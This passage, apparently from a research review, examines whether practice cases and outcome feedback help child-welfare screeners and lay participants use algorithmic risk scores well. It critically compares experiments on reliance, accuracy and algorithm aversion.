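However, the reason people write down is not always the reason for their decision. They can decide on impulse and then look for a justification, which is easy to find in a narrative full of concrete detail. It would be stronger evidence if participants cited the narrative more often after practice than before, or cited it mainly when they departed from the prediction. A better test would be to change the narrative while keeping the records and the score the same. If a novice closes a report when it contains only a vague rumour, but sends it on when it contains a neighbour's dated observations, the narrative is affecting the decision, whatever reason the novice writes down.

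If the novices explained their decisions in writing during the practice cases, some of the benefit may have come from writing the explanations. QIC-WD's *Self-Explanation in Training*, a summary of research for child welfare agencies, concludes that explaining material to oneself has a moderate positive effect on learning. Self-explanation works better than an instructor's explanations as a supplement to an initial lesson, and QIC-WD recommends that child welfare training include prompts for it. An agency that used the same cases without the written explanations could get a weaker result.

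### Resembling an experienced worker

How much the main finding means depends partly on how closely the novices resembled the workers. The loosest kind of resemblance is an equal rate of disagreement. Suppose a score implies a yes-or-no recommendation on each of 100 reports, and an experienced worker departs from it on 30. A novice also departs from it on 30, both before and after practice:

| | Novice departs from the score | Novice and worker both depart | Same decision as the worker |
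|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 30 reports | 9 reports | 58 of 100 |
| After practice | 30 reports | 24 reports | 88 of 100 |

Before practice, the overlap is what we would expect if the novice had picked 30 reports at random, because 30 percent of 30 is 9. After practice, the novice departs from the score on mostly the same reports as the worker. A comparison of rates would not show this improvement, and the untrained novice would look like a perfect match for the worker, although the two decide differently on 42 reports.

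Kawakami and colleagues' word "patterns" suggests that they compared more than overall rates. It could refer to how often people override high scores compared with low ones, for example, or to which individual reports they override. Case-by-case matching would be the strongest evidence that novices were responding to the same features as the workers, but it should be compared with how often experienced workers match one another. If two workers typically agree on 80 reports out of 100, a novice who agrees with each of them on 78 matches them about as well as they match each other.

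Even a close match with experienced workers' decisions doesn't show whether those workers use the score well. The best argument for treating their decisions as the standard is that they may notice needs that don't appear in the removal records. If experienced workers would investigate 12 of the 15 imagined reports in which a child needed help but no removal followed, a novice who learns to decide as they do will also investigate about 12.

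On the other hand, experience teaches people to judge well only if they can find out when they were wrong, which Allegheny's screeners rarely can. A worker with ten years on the hotline may be excellent at recognizing unusual reports but still hold a mistaken belief, such as that callers in custody disputes are nearly always lying, and colleagues may share it. A novice who picked up that belief would resemble the workers more closely but judge those reports no better.

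Office procedure can also shape how experienced workers disagree with a score. Allegheny's screeners need special approval to override the high-risk default but not the low-risk one, so even a screener who distrusts high and low scores equally may override the low ones more often. If researchers used office records as the standard for novices, they would be asking novices to match the effects of the approval rule as well as the workers' judgement. Researchers could avoid this by having both groups decide the same written cases under the same conditions, but then screeners couldn't question the caller as they can on a real phone call.

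It is also odd that novices acquired, within an online experiment, a pattern associated with years of work. The skill may be easy to teach once people can see many cases close together. Or the pattern may take little expertise, and most people who read the narratives attentively would settle into it after a few cases. An agency could welcome either explanation, because new staff could quickly learn to decide as their colleagues do, but neither would show that those decisions are good for children.

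### Learning the reports or learning the score

Practice can also change novices' disagreement with the score without teaching them anything about it. Imagine a novice who never looks at the score, which recommends investigating 50 of 100 reports and closing the other 50. At first, the novice finds nearly every account of a neglected child alarming, and sends 45 of the 50 high-scoring reports and 30 of the 50 low-scoring ones for investigation. The novice therefore disagrees with the score 35 times, 30 of them by choosing investigation when the score recommends closure.

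After reading several dozen reports, the novice knows better what an ordinary one looks like and becomes more selective. On another 100 reports with the same mix of scores, the novice sends on 38 of the high-scoring ones and 12 of the low-scoring ones. The novice now disagrees with the score 24 times, 12 in each direction. If experienced workers also disagree with the score about equally in both directions, the novice now resembles them. But the novice has learned only about the reports, and would have made the same decisions with the score hidden.

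To separate learning about the reports from learning about the score, a study could have one group practise with the score and another practise on the same reports without it, then test both groups with the score in view. If the groups perform alike, what they learned was probably about the reports. If the group that practised with the score uses it better, that group also learned something about the score. Kawakami and colleagues don't mention a group that practised without the score in their abstract.

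*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experimental study of cancer diagnosis, similarly distinguishes AI help during training from AI help during the task. Help during training gives learners an initial picture of the kind of problem they face, while help during the task adds information about the case in front of them. The paper argues that learners who start with a more accurate picture can evaluate each prediction better.

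If the same is true of screening, learning about the reports could be part of learning when to rely on the score. Someone who has read 60 reports can tell that a neighbour's observations with dates are unusually good evidence, which is a reason to give less weight to a low score based on sparse records. A newcomer may not realise how unusual the observations are. The novice who never looked at the score would learn this too, but the knowledge couldn't help them decide when to rely on the score until they started looking at it.

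### Whether feedback added anything

Kawakami and colleagues credit the opportunity to practise. Their abstract doesn't mention feedback, so it provides no evidence on whether feedback improved on practice alone. The 2022 sketches included immediate feedback, but these were plans for training and don't show its effect.

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) isolated the effect of feedback in an experiment with 94 novice counsellors, who each attended a 75-minute Zoom session. After a five-minute tutorial, they chatted by text for ten minutes with a patient simulated by a language model. The researchers then randomly assigned them to practise for 20 minutes with another simulated patient, either with or without AI feedback on their replies. Finally, everyone chatted for ten minutes with a third patient.

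Both groups practised, so a difference between them in the final chat would show the combined effect of the feedback and the experimenter's reminders to use it. After five minutes, the experimenter reminded the feedback group to look at the feedback, and after 15 minutes to review whatever remained. If both groups improved between the first chat and the last, the cause could be practice, greater ease with the chat program or an easier final patient. To measure the effect of practice itself, researchers would also need a randomized group that spent the 20 minutes on something else.

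If every group of novice screeners in an experiment practises, random assignment can show which version of practice works better, but it can't show that practice caused an improvement common to all the groups. To show that, researchers must compare the screeners with people who had practised less, or not at all, when they were tested.

Feedback on screening decisions would also complicate the comparison with experienced workers. If a trainer told novices after each practice case what experienced workers had decided, and the novices came to resemble those workers, the result would show only that people can learn the answers they are given. To find out whether the novices had learned more, researchers would have to test them on new reports and judge their decisions by a standard other than the workers' own. If novices came to resemble the workers without seeing their answers, that would be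 more surprising and would suggest that both groups were responding to something in the reports.

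## Does learning the outcome after each case improve use of a risk score?

In the most direct test so far, learning the outcome after each case made people's predictions worse. Green and Chen told one group of participants what had happened after every prediction, and this group was less accurate than people who saw the same score but never learned an outcome. Fogliato and colleagues gave people a round of practice with outcomes and then a round without, and found that the practice made them less likely to follow the algorithm. Their paper doesn't settle whether the practice made people better at using the algorithm.

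### Forty predictions, with the outcome after each

Green and Chen ran their experiments in March 2019 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. After they removed people who failed attention or comprehension checks, 1,156 participants remained in the pretrial setting and 732 in the lending setting. Each participant read 40 short profiles, drawn at random from a pool of 300, and estimated the chance that each defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release or that each borrower would default. They gave their estimates in steps of ten percentage points.

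Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to six conditions. One group saw no score, and another saw the score beside the person's profile. A third group found the score already filled in as their answer, which they could change. A fourth saw the score and which facts had pushed it up or down. A fifth gave an estimate before seeing the score and could then revise it. The last group, with 210 people in the pretrial setting and 113 in lending, saw the score, gave an estimate, and then learned what the defendant or borrower had done. Green and Chen meant this feedback as a simple form of training, but acknowledged that no court or lender could supply outcomes so quickly.

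The table gives average accuracy for the conditions that matter most here, on the version of the Brier score in which 1 is perfect:

| | Pretrial | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Score | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Own estimate first, then score | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Score, with the outcome after each case | 0.751 | 0.779 |
| The tool alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Learning the outcomes lowered participants' accuracy by 0.023 in both settings. This removed nearly all the benefit of having a risk score in the pretrial setting, but only about half in lending. Green and Chen write that every treatment except feedback reliably improved accuracy, though in lending, people who learned outcomes still did better on average than people with no score.

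The loss of 0.023 reduced participants' average bonus by less than five cents, but its size is easier to judge against the tool's accuracy. Green and Chen estimate that people who saw only the score would have done equally badly if the tool had been 2.5 percent less accurate in the pretrial setting, or 2.9 percent less accurate in lending.

People who saw the risk score did worse than someone could expect to do by answering "30 percent" for all 40 cases, and people who also learned the outcomes fell further short. In the pretrial pool, 32.3 percent of defendants violated the terms of their release, and in the loan pool 26 percent of borrowers defaulted, so answering "30 percent" every time would be expected to average about 0.781 in the pretrial setting and 0.806 in lending. The overall rate is the easiest thing to learn from outcomes, since a typical participant would have seen about 13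 violations or 10 defaults in 40 cases. People in the outcome group either didn't learn it or didn't use it.

The statistical evidence for the loss is good, but weaker than the reported probability suggests. Green and Chen report a probability below one in a million that chance alone would produce the pretrial difference. That figure is consistent with the small effect they report only if the test treated each of about 16,000 predictions as independent. Forty predictions by one person are not independent, because someone who favours extreme answers will give many of them. If the predictions carried only a fifth as much information as the test assumed, the loss would still be a little over two standard errors in the pretrial setting and about two in lending. Since it appeared in both settings, it is probably real. The smaller advantage of committing to an estimate first would not be statistically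 significant after the same correction.

### What changed after the first outcome

People in the outcome group copied the score less often after the first case. In the pretrial setting, 42.9 percent of them gave exactly the score's figure on the first case, before they had seen any outcome. On the remaining 39 cases, the share ranged from 22.9 to 31.4 percent. Their estimates also moved towards the ends of the scale. After the first case, estimates of 0 percent became 1.8 times as common in the pretrial setting and 2.8 times as common in lending.

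An exact match is a strict test of reliance, though. Someone who sees a score of 20 percent, accepts that the defendant is low-risk and answers "0 percent" has not matched the score but has hardly rejected it. The experiment also lacked a group that learned outcomes without seeing a score, and people in such a group might also have moved towards answers of 0 and 100 percent. If so, seeing outcomes made people worse at estimating probabilities in general, and this had little to do with how they used the tool.

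People did not learn how good the tool was from seeing 40 outcomes, either. At the end, participants rated their confidence in their own decisions and the algorithm's accuracy on five-point scales. Each person had seen a different 40 cases, so the tool had done better for some than for others. In the outcome group, neither rating had a detectable relation to actual performance in either setting. This was a hard test, because the sets of cases differed only by chance, and the tool's average over 40 cases would rarely have been far from its overall average.

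Learning the outcomes also did not help people give the score more weight in the cases where it was more accurate. In lending, the weight they gave it showed no relation to its accuracy, and in the pretrial setting they tended to give it more weight when it was less accurate. The same was true of the group that saw only the score.

Showing participants the outcomes may also have widened a racial gap in their estimates. Pretrial participants saw each defendant's race, which the model did not use. Among those who saw only the score, estimates relative to the score were 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The gap was 4.1 points in the outcome group, whose estimates averaged 1.3 points above the score for Black defendants and 2.8 points below it for white defendants. Green and Chen conclude that feedback worsened biased use of the score, but their other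 measure doesn't support this. It compares how strongly the score raises estimates for Black and for white defendants, and the difference was 0.38 both with and without outcomes.

### Fifteen cases with outcomes, then fifteen without

An agency that trains screeners on old cases needs to know what they do after training, when they no longer see outcomes. Green and Chen's participants saw outcomes throughout the study. Fogliato and colleagues did separate training from testing, but they mainly wanted to know whether people defer more to an algorithm that tends to agree with them, as they often do with other people.

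Their participants, also Mechanical Turk workers, read about people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006 and predicted whether each one would be rearrested within three years. For every case, they first answered alone, then saw the algorithm's estimated probability and yes-or-no prediction and could revise their answers. In the first round of 15 cases, only some participants also learned whether the person had been rearrested. Nobody learned the outcomes in the second round of 15.

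The researchers built two models so that they could control how often the algorithm agreed with a participant without inventing advice. Both were right about 66 percent of the time on a test set, but they sometimes gave opposite answers. The first round included 10 "hard" cases on which the models disagreed and 5 "easy" ones on which both gave the same answer with fairly high confidence. For example, if one model put a defendant's chance of rearrest at 42 percent and the other at 57 percent, and the participant had predicted no rearrest, the software displayed 42 percent to agree or 57 percent to disagree. The advice matched the participant's first answer on 9, 5 or 1 of the 10 hard cases, depending on the arm. In the second round, everyone saw predictions from the same model.

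People who learned the outcomes agreed with the algorithm less often afterward. In the arm where the algorithm had usually disagreed with people, this feedback lowered later agreement from 0.76 to 0.66, or by one and a half cases in 15, and agreement was also lower after feedback in the other arms. The researchers had predicted this before they ran the experiment, and it was one of their few predictions that the results supported. How often the algorithm had agreed with people earlier had little effect on how far they followed it later, and less than feedback did.

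People who had learned outcomes relied on the algorithm less. They switched to its answer less often when their first answer differed from it, and they moved their probability estimates less far towards the algorithm's. The drop in agreement alone would not have shown this, because practice could have lowered agreement by changing people's own first answers.

### Less reliance, or better reliance?

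The paper doesn't compare the accuracy of people who learned outcomes with that of people who didn't. The agreement rates alone are compatible with almost any level of accuracy, so the paper doesn't show whether the drop in reliance helped.

The practice cases give some reason to think the new wariness was sensible. On each hard case, one model had to be right and the other wrong, and participants were right on only 45 percent of these cases. If that figure describes their first answers, the advice shown was right on about 4.6 of the 10 hard cases when it usually agreed with people, and on about 5.4 when it usually disagreed. Anyone who kept count would have noticed that the algorithm was little better than a coin toss on two thirds of the practice cases.

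Ideally, people would have learned to rely less on the algorithm in hard cases and to keep following it in easy ones. They may instead have learned to distrust it in general, which would have led them to reject sound advice as well. Fogliato and colleagues checked the hard cases separately and found that people relied on the algorithm less after feedback, which is consistent with both possibilities. They don't report the same comparison for the easy cases, where reliance should have fallen only if people had come to distrust the algorithm in general.

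The choice of practice cases matters for the same reason. Ten of the 15 cases in the first round were hard, compared with 8 of 15 in the second, so practice probably made the algorithm look slightly worse than it would be in the second round. A course filled with instructive, borderline reports could have a larger effect, because trainees would learn the tool's record on those reports, which might be much worse than its record on an ordinary day's calls.

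The high exclusion rate is another reason for caution. The researchers recruited 862 people and excluded 369 of them (43 percent) for failing attention checks that were deliberately harder than usual. That left 493 people across 18 combinations of agreement, payment and feedback, or about 80 for each combination of agreement and feedback. The checks came during the first round, when some participants were already being told the outcome after each case. If this feedback kept some people attentive who would otherwise have failed the checks, the remaining feedback and no-feedback groups were not quite comparable. The paper does not report exclusions by group.

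The stakes were also low, with a correct answer in the second round earning between 18 and 36 cents. Changing which kind of correct answer paid more had no detectable effect on what people predicted or how much they relied on the algorithm. Larger rewards for accuracy might not have helped. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance* (Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, 2019), a set of experiments on bail decisions, paying participants to find the truth did not make them more responsive to a machine's advice, but paying them to follow the advice did. Both results are weak evidence about screeners, whose mistakes might leave a child in danger.

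### Speed dating, where feedback raised reliance

Outcome feedback does not always turn people against a score. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with the same design, one with 800 people from Mechanical Turk and one with 711 from Prolific, a similar site. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events, including how each partner had rated the other, and estimated the chance that the couple would want a second date. After estimating all 12 couples alone, they saw the same couples again with a model's prediction, from 0 to 100 percent, and revised their estimates. Some participants learned after each revision whether the couple had gone on to a second date. The first two couples were for practice and didn't count.

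Feedback raised the model's influence on people's estimates by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The researchers also tested explanations of the model's predictions, which had no robust effect. Feedback improved accuracy less than it raised the model's influence, and the improvement in accuracy was clear only in the Mechanical Turk experiment.

Ahn and colleagues looked for the reason and found that feedback made two kinds of estimates more common. The share of estimates that went beyond the model's prediction rose from 8.5 to 21.3 percent. For example, someone who started at 40 percent and then saw a prediction of 70 might answer 90. The share that moved away from the prediction rose from 3.2 to 6.6 percent. People who learned outcomes had more very small errors and more very large errors than people who didn't.

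When people learned that following the model had made their estimate worse for one couple, the model also had less influence on their estimate for the next. People who hadn't learned the outcome showed no such reaction. This is a poor way to decide when to rely on the model, because one bad result is weak evidence of whether it is right about a different couple. After such a result, people's errors tended to grow on the next couple.

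### How far the experiments disagree

Set side by side, the three studies seem to conflict:

| | Green and Chen | Fogliato and colleagues | Ahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with outcomes | 40 | 15 | 12, of which 10 counted |
| Where reliance was measured | the same cases | 15 later cases without outcomes | the same cases |
| Own estimate before the score | no | yes | yes |
| Reliance with feedback | fewer exact matches | lower | higher |
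| Accuracy with feedback | lower | not compared | slightly higher in one experiment |

The findings conflict partly because the studies measure reliance differently. If a person starts at 50 percent, sees a prediction of 70 and answers 100, Green and Chen would count this as a failure to match the score. Ahn and colleagues would record an influence of 2.5, well above the value of 1 for someone who adopts the prediction. If seeing outcomes leads people to give extreme answers, reliance would fall on Green and Chen's measure but rise on Ahn and colleagues'.

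Something similar is true of accuracy. Ahn and colleagues mainly measured the absolute difference between the estimate and the outcome, which rewards overstatement. If a couple has a 70 percent chance of a second date, someone who says 70 can expect an error of 0.42, while someone who says 100 can expect 0.30. Under the Brier score, which squares the error, saying 70 gives the better expected score. In Ahn and colleagues' data, estimates kept improving on the absolute measure until people had moved about twice as far as the model's prediction would justify. A supplement repeats the analysis with squared errors, but the results in the body of the paper use the absolute measure, whereas Green and Chen's measure penalises extreme answers.

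The measures can't fully explain the difference in results. Fogliato and colleagues counted yes-or-no agreement, so a person who overstated the algorithm's view still counted as agreeing with it, yet agreement still fell. A likelier reason is that the outcomes showed participants how accurate each algorithm was. The dating model was right about 79 percent of the time and on average clearly better than the participants, while the rearrest algorithm did no better than chance on most of the practice cases. People may have relied more on the tool that looked accurate and less on the one that didn't, which would be reasonable but isn't the same as knowing which individual predictions to trust.

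Participants in these experiments also had almost no chance to show that skill. The loan, rearrest and dating profiles contained the same facts that the models used, and the pretrial profiles added only race and gender. No participant had spoken to anyone who knew the defendant or the couple. Most people could therefore hardly have done better than to copy the score, and Green and Chen's tool did outperform every group of participants. So the experiments test whether learning outcomes helps people use a score well when it already reflects nearly everything they know. A screener on the phone with a teacher may hear details that the score leaves out. Learning outcomes might teach the screener which of those details justify an override, or it might produce the same swing to extremes, but no experiment of this kind has tested this.

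The participants were also lay people working quickly. Their pay and hourly earnings imply that Green and Chen's participants spent about 15 minutes on the tutorial, the surveys and all 40 predictions. Professionals might take more care with each outcome, or might have firmer habits that outcomes wouldn't change. Green and Chen don't claim to know how professionals would respond, and they wrote in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), a short summary of their research, that Mechanical Turk experiments "are no substitute for in situ evaluations".

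### Newer experiments

No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomized outcome feedback on a probabilistic risk score. The closest study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), tested advice from a chatbot. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot and could change their answers. In the first four discussions, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The fifth discussion was used to measure how much this record had affected participants.

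When people learned the right answer after each discussion, they went along with a consistently helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the helpful assistant 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent. One of the four experiments randomized feedback as well as helpfulness, and it also found that people adjusted to the assistant's record only when they had feedback. Reliance began high and fell when the assistant was wrong, so people adjusted mostly by learning to trust bad assistants less.

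These results favor feedback much more than Green and Chen's do, but the task was easier. The correct answer to a physics question shows at once whether the advice was good, whereas a risk score of 30 percent may be exactly right even if the defendant misses court. People can also distinguish an adviser who is always right from one who is always wrong more easily than they can recognize the middling record of a real risk score. In the first of the four experiments, all 123 students received feedback. The assistant affected their confidence more when its record was helpful than when it was right half the time, but there was no detectable difference between being right half the time and being wrong every time.

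Two other recent experiments are closer in subject to risk scores, but every participant received feedback, so neither can show what feedback adds. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer with a stated confidence from 0 to 100 percent, judged whether the answer was correct and immediately learned whether they were right. They did this 50 times. The experimenters varied whether the stated confidence was accurate, too high, too low or reversed.

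In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. Before seeing any AI predictions, they judged 100 images and learned the true answer after each one. Almost half of their estimates in that phase were either at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent, although they classified only about 70 percent of the images correctly. Green and Chen's outcome group gave similarly extreme answers. But the study had no group that practised on the images without learning the answers, so we cannot tell whether the feedback encouraged extreme estimates or whether novices give such estimates anyway.

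*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation. Participants received no feedback and showed no sign of learning overall. The paper proposes follow-up experiments that would tell people the true answer, the AI's accuracy, or how accurate both their own first judgement and the AI's recommendation had been. Comparing these would show whether people learn how reliable the AI is, learn how reliable they are themselves, or carry on as before. Green and Chen's participants could in principle have worked out the AI's accuracy and their own from the 40 outcomes they saw, but they had to keep count in their heads.

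## Why can outcome feedback mislead, and what do people learn without it?

If a risk score is calibrated, about 30 of every 100 cases scored at 30 percent will have the predicted event. Those events don't show that anything is wrong with the score, but a trainee who learns the outcomes one at a time can easily take each of them for a mistake.

### What chance hides

Suppose a trainee thinks it equally likely that defendants of a certain kind miss court 30 percent of the time or 50 percent. If one such defendant misses court, the trainee's confidence in the 30 percent figure should fall only from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. If the defendant appears, it should rise to about 58 percent. Even ten cases leave a lot of room for luck. In groups of ten defendants with a calibrated score of 30 percent, between one and five will miss court about 92 percent of the time.

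It is harder still for trainees to find out whether a tool is better than they are. Suppose the tool gives the right yes-or-no answer in 66 percent of cases and the trainee in 61 percent, and they disagree in 25 percent. In every disagreement one of them must be right. Out of 100 cases, then, the tool alone is right in 15 and the trainee alone in 10. The other 75 say nothing about which is better. The tool's advantage is 5 percentage points, and the uncertainty around it is:

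standard error = √((0.25 − 0.05²) ÷ number of cases)

After 100 cases, the standard error is about 5 points, as large as the advantage. The advantage reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance, only after about 400 cases. Even then, about half of trainees would see an advantage below that threshold.

Practice sessions are much shorter. Fogliato and colleagues' practice round had fifteen cases, which would include about four disagreements with the tool, and the tool would have a 60% chance of being right in each.

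| Practice cases | Disagreements | Chance that the tool does no better than the trainee |
|---|---|---|
| about 15 | 4 | 52% |
| 40 | 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 25 | 15% |
| 400 | 100 | 3% |

A strong pattern takes far fewer cases to see. In the earlier example of a hundred reports, the tool was right in 18 of 20 disagreements about families with long records and in 2 of 20 about newcomers. After 25 reports, a trainee would have met about five disagreements of each kind. There is about a 98 percent chance that the tool would be right in most of the five about families with long records and wrong in most of the five about newcomers. However, the trainee would already have to suspect that record length matters. Every report contains dozens of details, and after 25 reports some irrelevant ones will also seem to separate the tool's successes from its failures.

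People may also use only some of the outcomes they have seen. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, describe a theory in which people judge a new case by the first few examples that come to mind, so that even long experience works like a small sample. They also report an experiment by Dougherty in which people studied the symptoms and diseases of either 80 or 240 fictitious patients. The group that studied 240 later diagnosed new patients more accurately and was hardly any more confident. Neither group made predictions while studying, so they had no wrong guesses of their own to learn from.

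This arithmetic applies to any risk score, but it can't by itself explain why Green and Chen's participants did worse when they learned the outcomes. Someone who ignored 40 uninformative outcomes would have done no worse, so the participants must have reacted to the outcomes they saw.

### Giving up on a rule after it errs

People may react by no longer using the tool. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, studied what leads people to use or abandon a simple rule for making predictions. Neumann, Hengeveld and colleagues (2022), in *Education Increases Decision-rule Use*, explain that the 1986 study used simulated data in which any information outside the rule was random, so nobody could beat the rule except by luck. Outcome feedback made people's judgements less consistent and therefore less accurate. Paying people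 for accuracy also made their predictions worse, but telling them that the rule was more accurate than intuition made them use it more and predict better.

Arkes and colleagues suggested that people who have just been wrong tend to switch strategies, and cannot tell whether the old one was the best available. Switching can reduce accuracy. If a rule answers a yes-or-no question correctly 75 percent of the time, someone who always follows it will be right equally often. Someone who overrides it in a random quarter of cases will be right only 62.5 percent of the time.

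Sieck and Arkes describe a baseball task from the same paper. For each of 19 seasons, participants picked which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award. The researchers told them that always choosing the player whose team finished highest would be right about 75 percent of the time. People who knew less about baseball followed this rule more often and did better, while those who knew more were more confident. The researchers didn't assign people to know more or less, so something else about the more knowledgeable participants may explain the difference.

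Not every study has replicated the finding about payment. In a study that used real data, Neumann and colleagues paid people for accurate predictions about human performance, and the payments slightly increased use of the rule.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested more directly what happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and forecast business students' performance as a class percentile. Some first went through 15 practice cases and learned the true percentile after each. Depending on their group, they saw how well their own forecasts, a statistical model's forecasts, or both had done. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten further students. Study 3b had the same structure but only ten practice cases, and participants ranked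 American states by the number of departing airline passengers.

Two reanalyses of the original data, *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings*, give the number who chose the model:

| What participants had seen | Study 1: students | Study 3b: airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59 of 91 (65%) | 145 of 267 (54%) |
| Their own results | 57 of 90 (63%) | 157 of 261 (60%) |
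| The model's results | 23 of 90 (26%) | 111 of 253 (44%) |
| Both | 21 of 90 (23%) | 106 of 255 (42%) |

People who saw outcomes beside their own forecasts chose the model about as often as people who saw no results. Choices shifted only when people saw the model's errors. Yet the model was more accurate than people in every study, and in the airline task people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83 percent of those who saw both sets of results saw that the model's forecasts were more accurate. Even these people chose the model less often than people who hadn't seen its results, although in one of the four comparisons the difference could easily have been due to chance.

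Participants were right to lose some confidence in the model after watching it forecast. In Study 3b, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while its actual record was equivalent to 6. Those who had watched it expected about 15, which was still too high but much closer. But confidence in the human forecaster, who made larger errors, fell reliably in only one of the four studies that tested this.

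Participants in these studies also had to use the model for all the forecasts that counted or for none of them, whereas a screener who decides case by case could react to an error more mildly. The model's errors were unusually easy to see. In the admissions task, it missed by an average of about 23 percentile points, but nobody can tell from a single case how far off a 30 percent risk score was.

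The reanalyses show that Dietvorst and colleagues calculated their results correctly, but they include no new participants. The researchers ran Study 3b, a larger repeat of Study 3a, because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results. No independent team appears to have published a direct replication. However, *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a related 2017 experiment by Prahl and Van Swol in which people also relied less on an algorithm's advice after it erred. The paper mentions inflated initial expectations and doubts that an algorithm can learn from its mistakes as possible reasons.

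None of this means that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and they describe earlier tests as mixed. People may also reject good advice because they are confident in their own answers, rather than averse to algorithms. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), about 45 percent of both the general public and a sample from the West Point military academy failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm, and the paper acknowledges that confidence in their first answers may explain this.

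The evidence for this explanation is indirect for risk scores. Fogliato and colleagues' participants relied less on the rearrest algorithm after seeing outcomes, but they had good reason to, because the algorithm had done poorly on the practice cases. To test the explanation directly, researchers would need a group that learned the outcomes without being shown how the score did on the same cases.

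### Outcomes and cues

Even people who keep using a score may change how much weight they give it each time an outcome surprises them. Psychologists have studied this since the 1950s by asking people to predict an event many times from several cues, each only loosely related to it. The experimenter can report the outcome after each prediction. Or, after a block of cases, the experimenter can give cognitive feedback, which describes how strongly each cue is related to the event and how much weight the person has been giving it.

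After 20 practice reports, for example, a trainer might tell a screener that earlier foster care placements strongly predicted later removal, that the caller's tone of voice did not predict it at all, and that the screener had given the two equal weight. This would tell the screener what to change, which 20 separate outcomes would not. *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) separated these kinds of information by adding periodic messages to ordinary outcome feedback. Some messages gave the percentage of correct answers, some showed how well each cue predicted the event, and some described how the person was using the cues.

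Outcome feedback alone can make performance worse in such tasks. Sieck and Arkes cite a 1973 experiment by Hammond, Summers and Deane in which people who were told the correct answer each time did worse than people who weren't. In 1991, *Learning from Feedback* noted that researchers had long recognised that outcome feedback is ambiguous and can even mislead.

Readjusting estimates after each outcome can worsen a trainee's Brier score. If the true chance of an event is 30 percent, an estimate that differs from it worsens the score, on average, by the square of the difference. Estimates of 45 percent and 15 percent each worsen it by 0.15², or 0.0225. A trainee who alternates between them loses that much each time, even though the estimates average 30 percent. Green and Chen's participants lost about as much when they learned outcomes, but nobody has tested whether this kind of readjusting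 was the reason.

Maddox and Bohil had participants sort visual patterns into categories with unequal gains and losses for right and wrong answers. Some feedback gave the correct category, and some gave the answer that the best possible decision-maker would have chosen. Performance improved over time with feedback on the best choice but stayed about level with feedback on the correct category, probably because the best choice for a given pattern is always the same, while the correct category varies by chance. Immediate and delayed feedback worked equally well, but a delay within an experiment is far shorter than the two years a screener might wait to learn of a removal.

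An agency can give feedback based on the best decision only if someone knows what that decision is. Maddox and Bohil could calculate it because they had designed the task. Nobody can do that for a neglect report, but a trainer could tell screeners how often removal followed among investigated families with similar scores and similar calls. This would replace a single chance outcome with a frequency, but it wouldn't settle whether removal is the right standard for judging the decision.

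Trainees also need to know how good their own judgement is. Sieck and Arkes gave students five facts about a person and asked whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. The students could consult an equation that was right 77 percent of the time, but they seldom did. They were less accurate than the equation and highly overconfident. Learning the outcome of each case during a first phase didn't make them less overconfident, and neither did an ordinary summary of how their confidence compared with their accuracy. In the third experiment, an enhanced version of this summary reduced their overconfidence, and they then relied more on the equation and judged better.

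These findings come from studies of pattern sorting, laboratory cues and survey answers. None of the experiments on rearrest, pretrial violations or loans compared outcome feedback with cue-by-cue feedback. The idea that cue-by-cue feedback would help people use a risk score is therefore a reasonable guess from other tasks.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In those experiments, participants' predictions had no effect on which outcomes they saw, so missing outcomes cannot explain the results. Screeners' decisions, however, do affect which outcomes they see. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, mention a similar case in college admissions, where a college cannot observe how a rejected student would have done.

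If 100 neglect reports have the same risk score, it might imply a 30 percent chance of removal for each one the county investigates. Suppose half of the calls sound worrying and half sound mild. If the county investigated all of them, courts would remove 24 children from the worrying half and 6 from the mild half, so the score is exactly right for the whole group. But the screener sends only the worrying half for investigation and later learns that 24 of those 50 cases, or 48 percent, ended in removal. The score now seems much too low, even though it is accurate for all 100 reports, because the screener used what they heard on the phone to choose which cases to investigate. The screener also never finds out about the other 6 children, unless someone reports the family again or something terrible happens.

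The same gap distorts what screeners can learn about their overrides. An outcome eventually appears when a screener investigates a family despite a low score, but usually not when a screener closes a report despite a high one. Suppose 5 percent of low-scoring reports would lead to removal, and a perceptive screener picks out a set in which 20 percent do. These families are at four times the usual risk for low-scoring reports, yet four of every five of these overrides will look mistaken. Meanwhile, a screener who wrongly dismisses high scores gets no feedback on those decisions. Over time, outcome feedback could teach both screeners to stop questioning low scores without correcting the second screener's worse habit of dismissing high ones.

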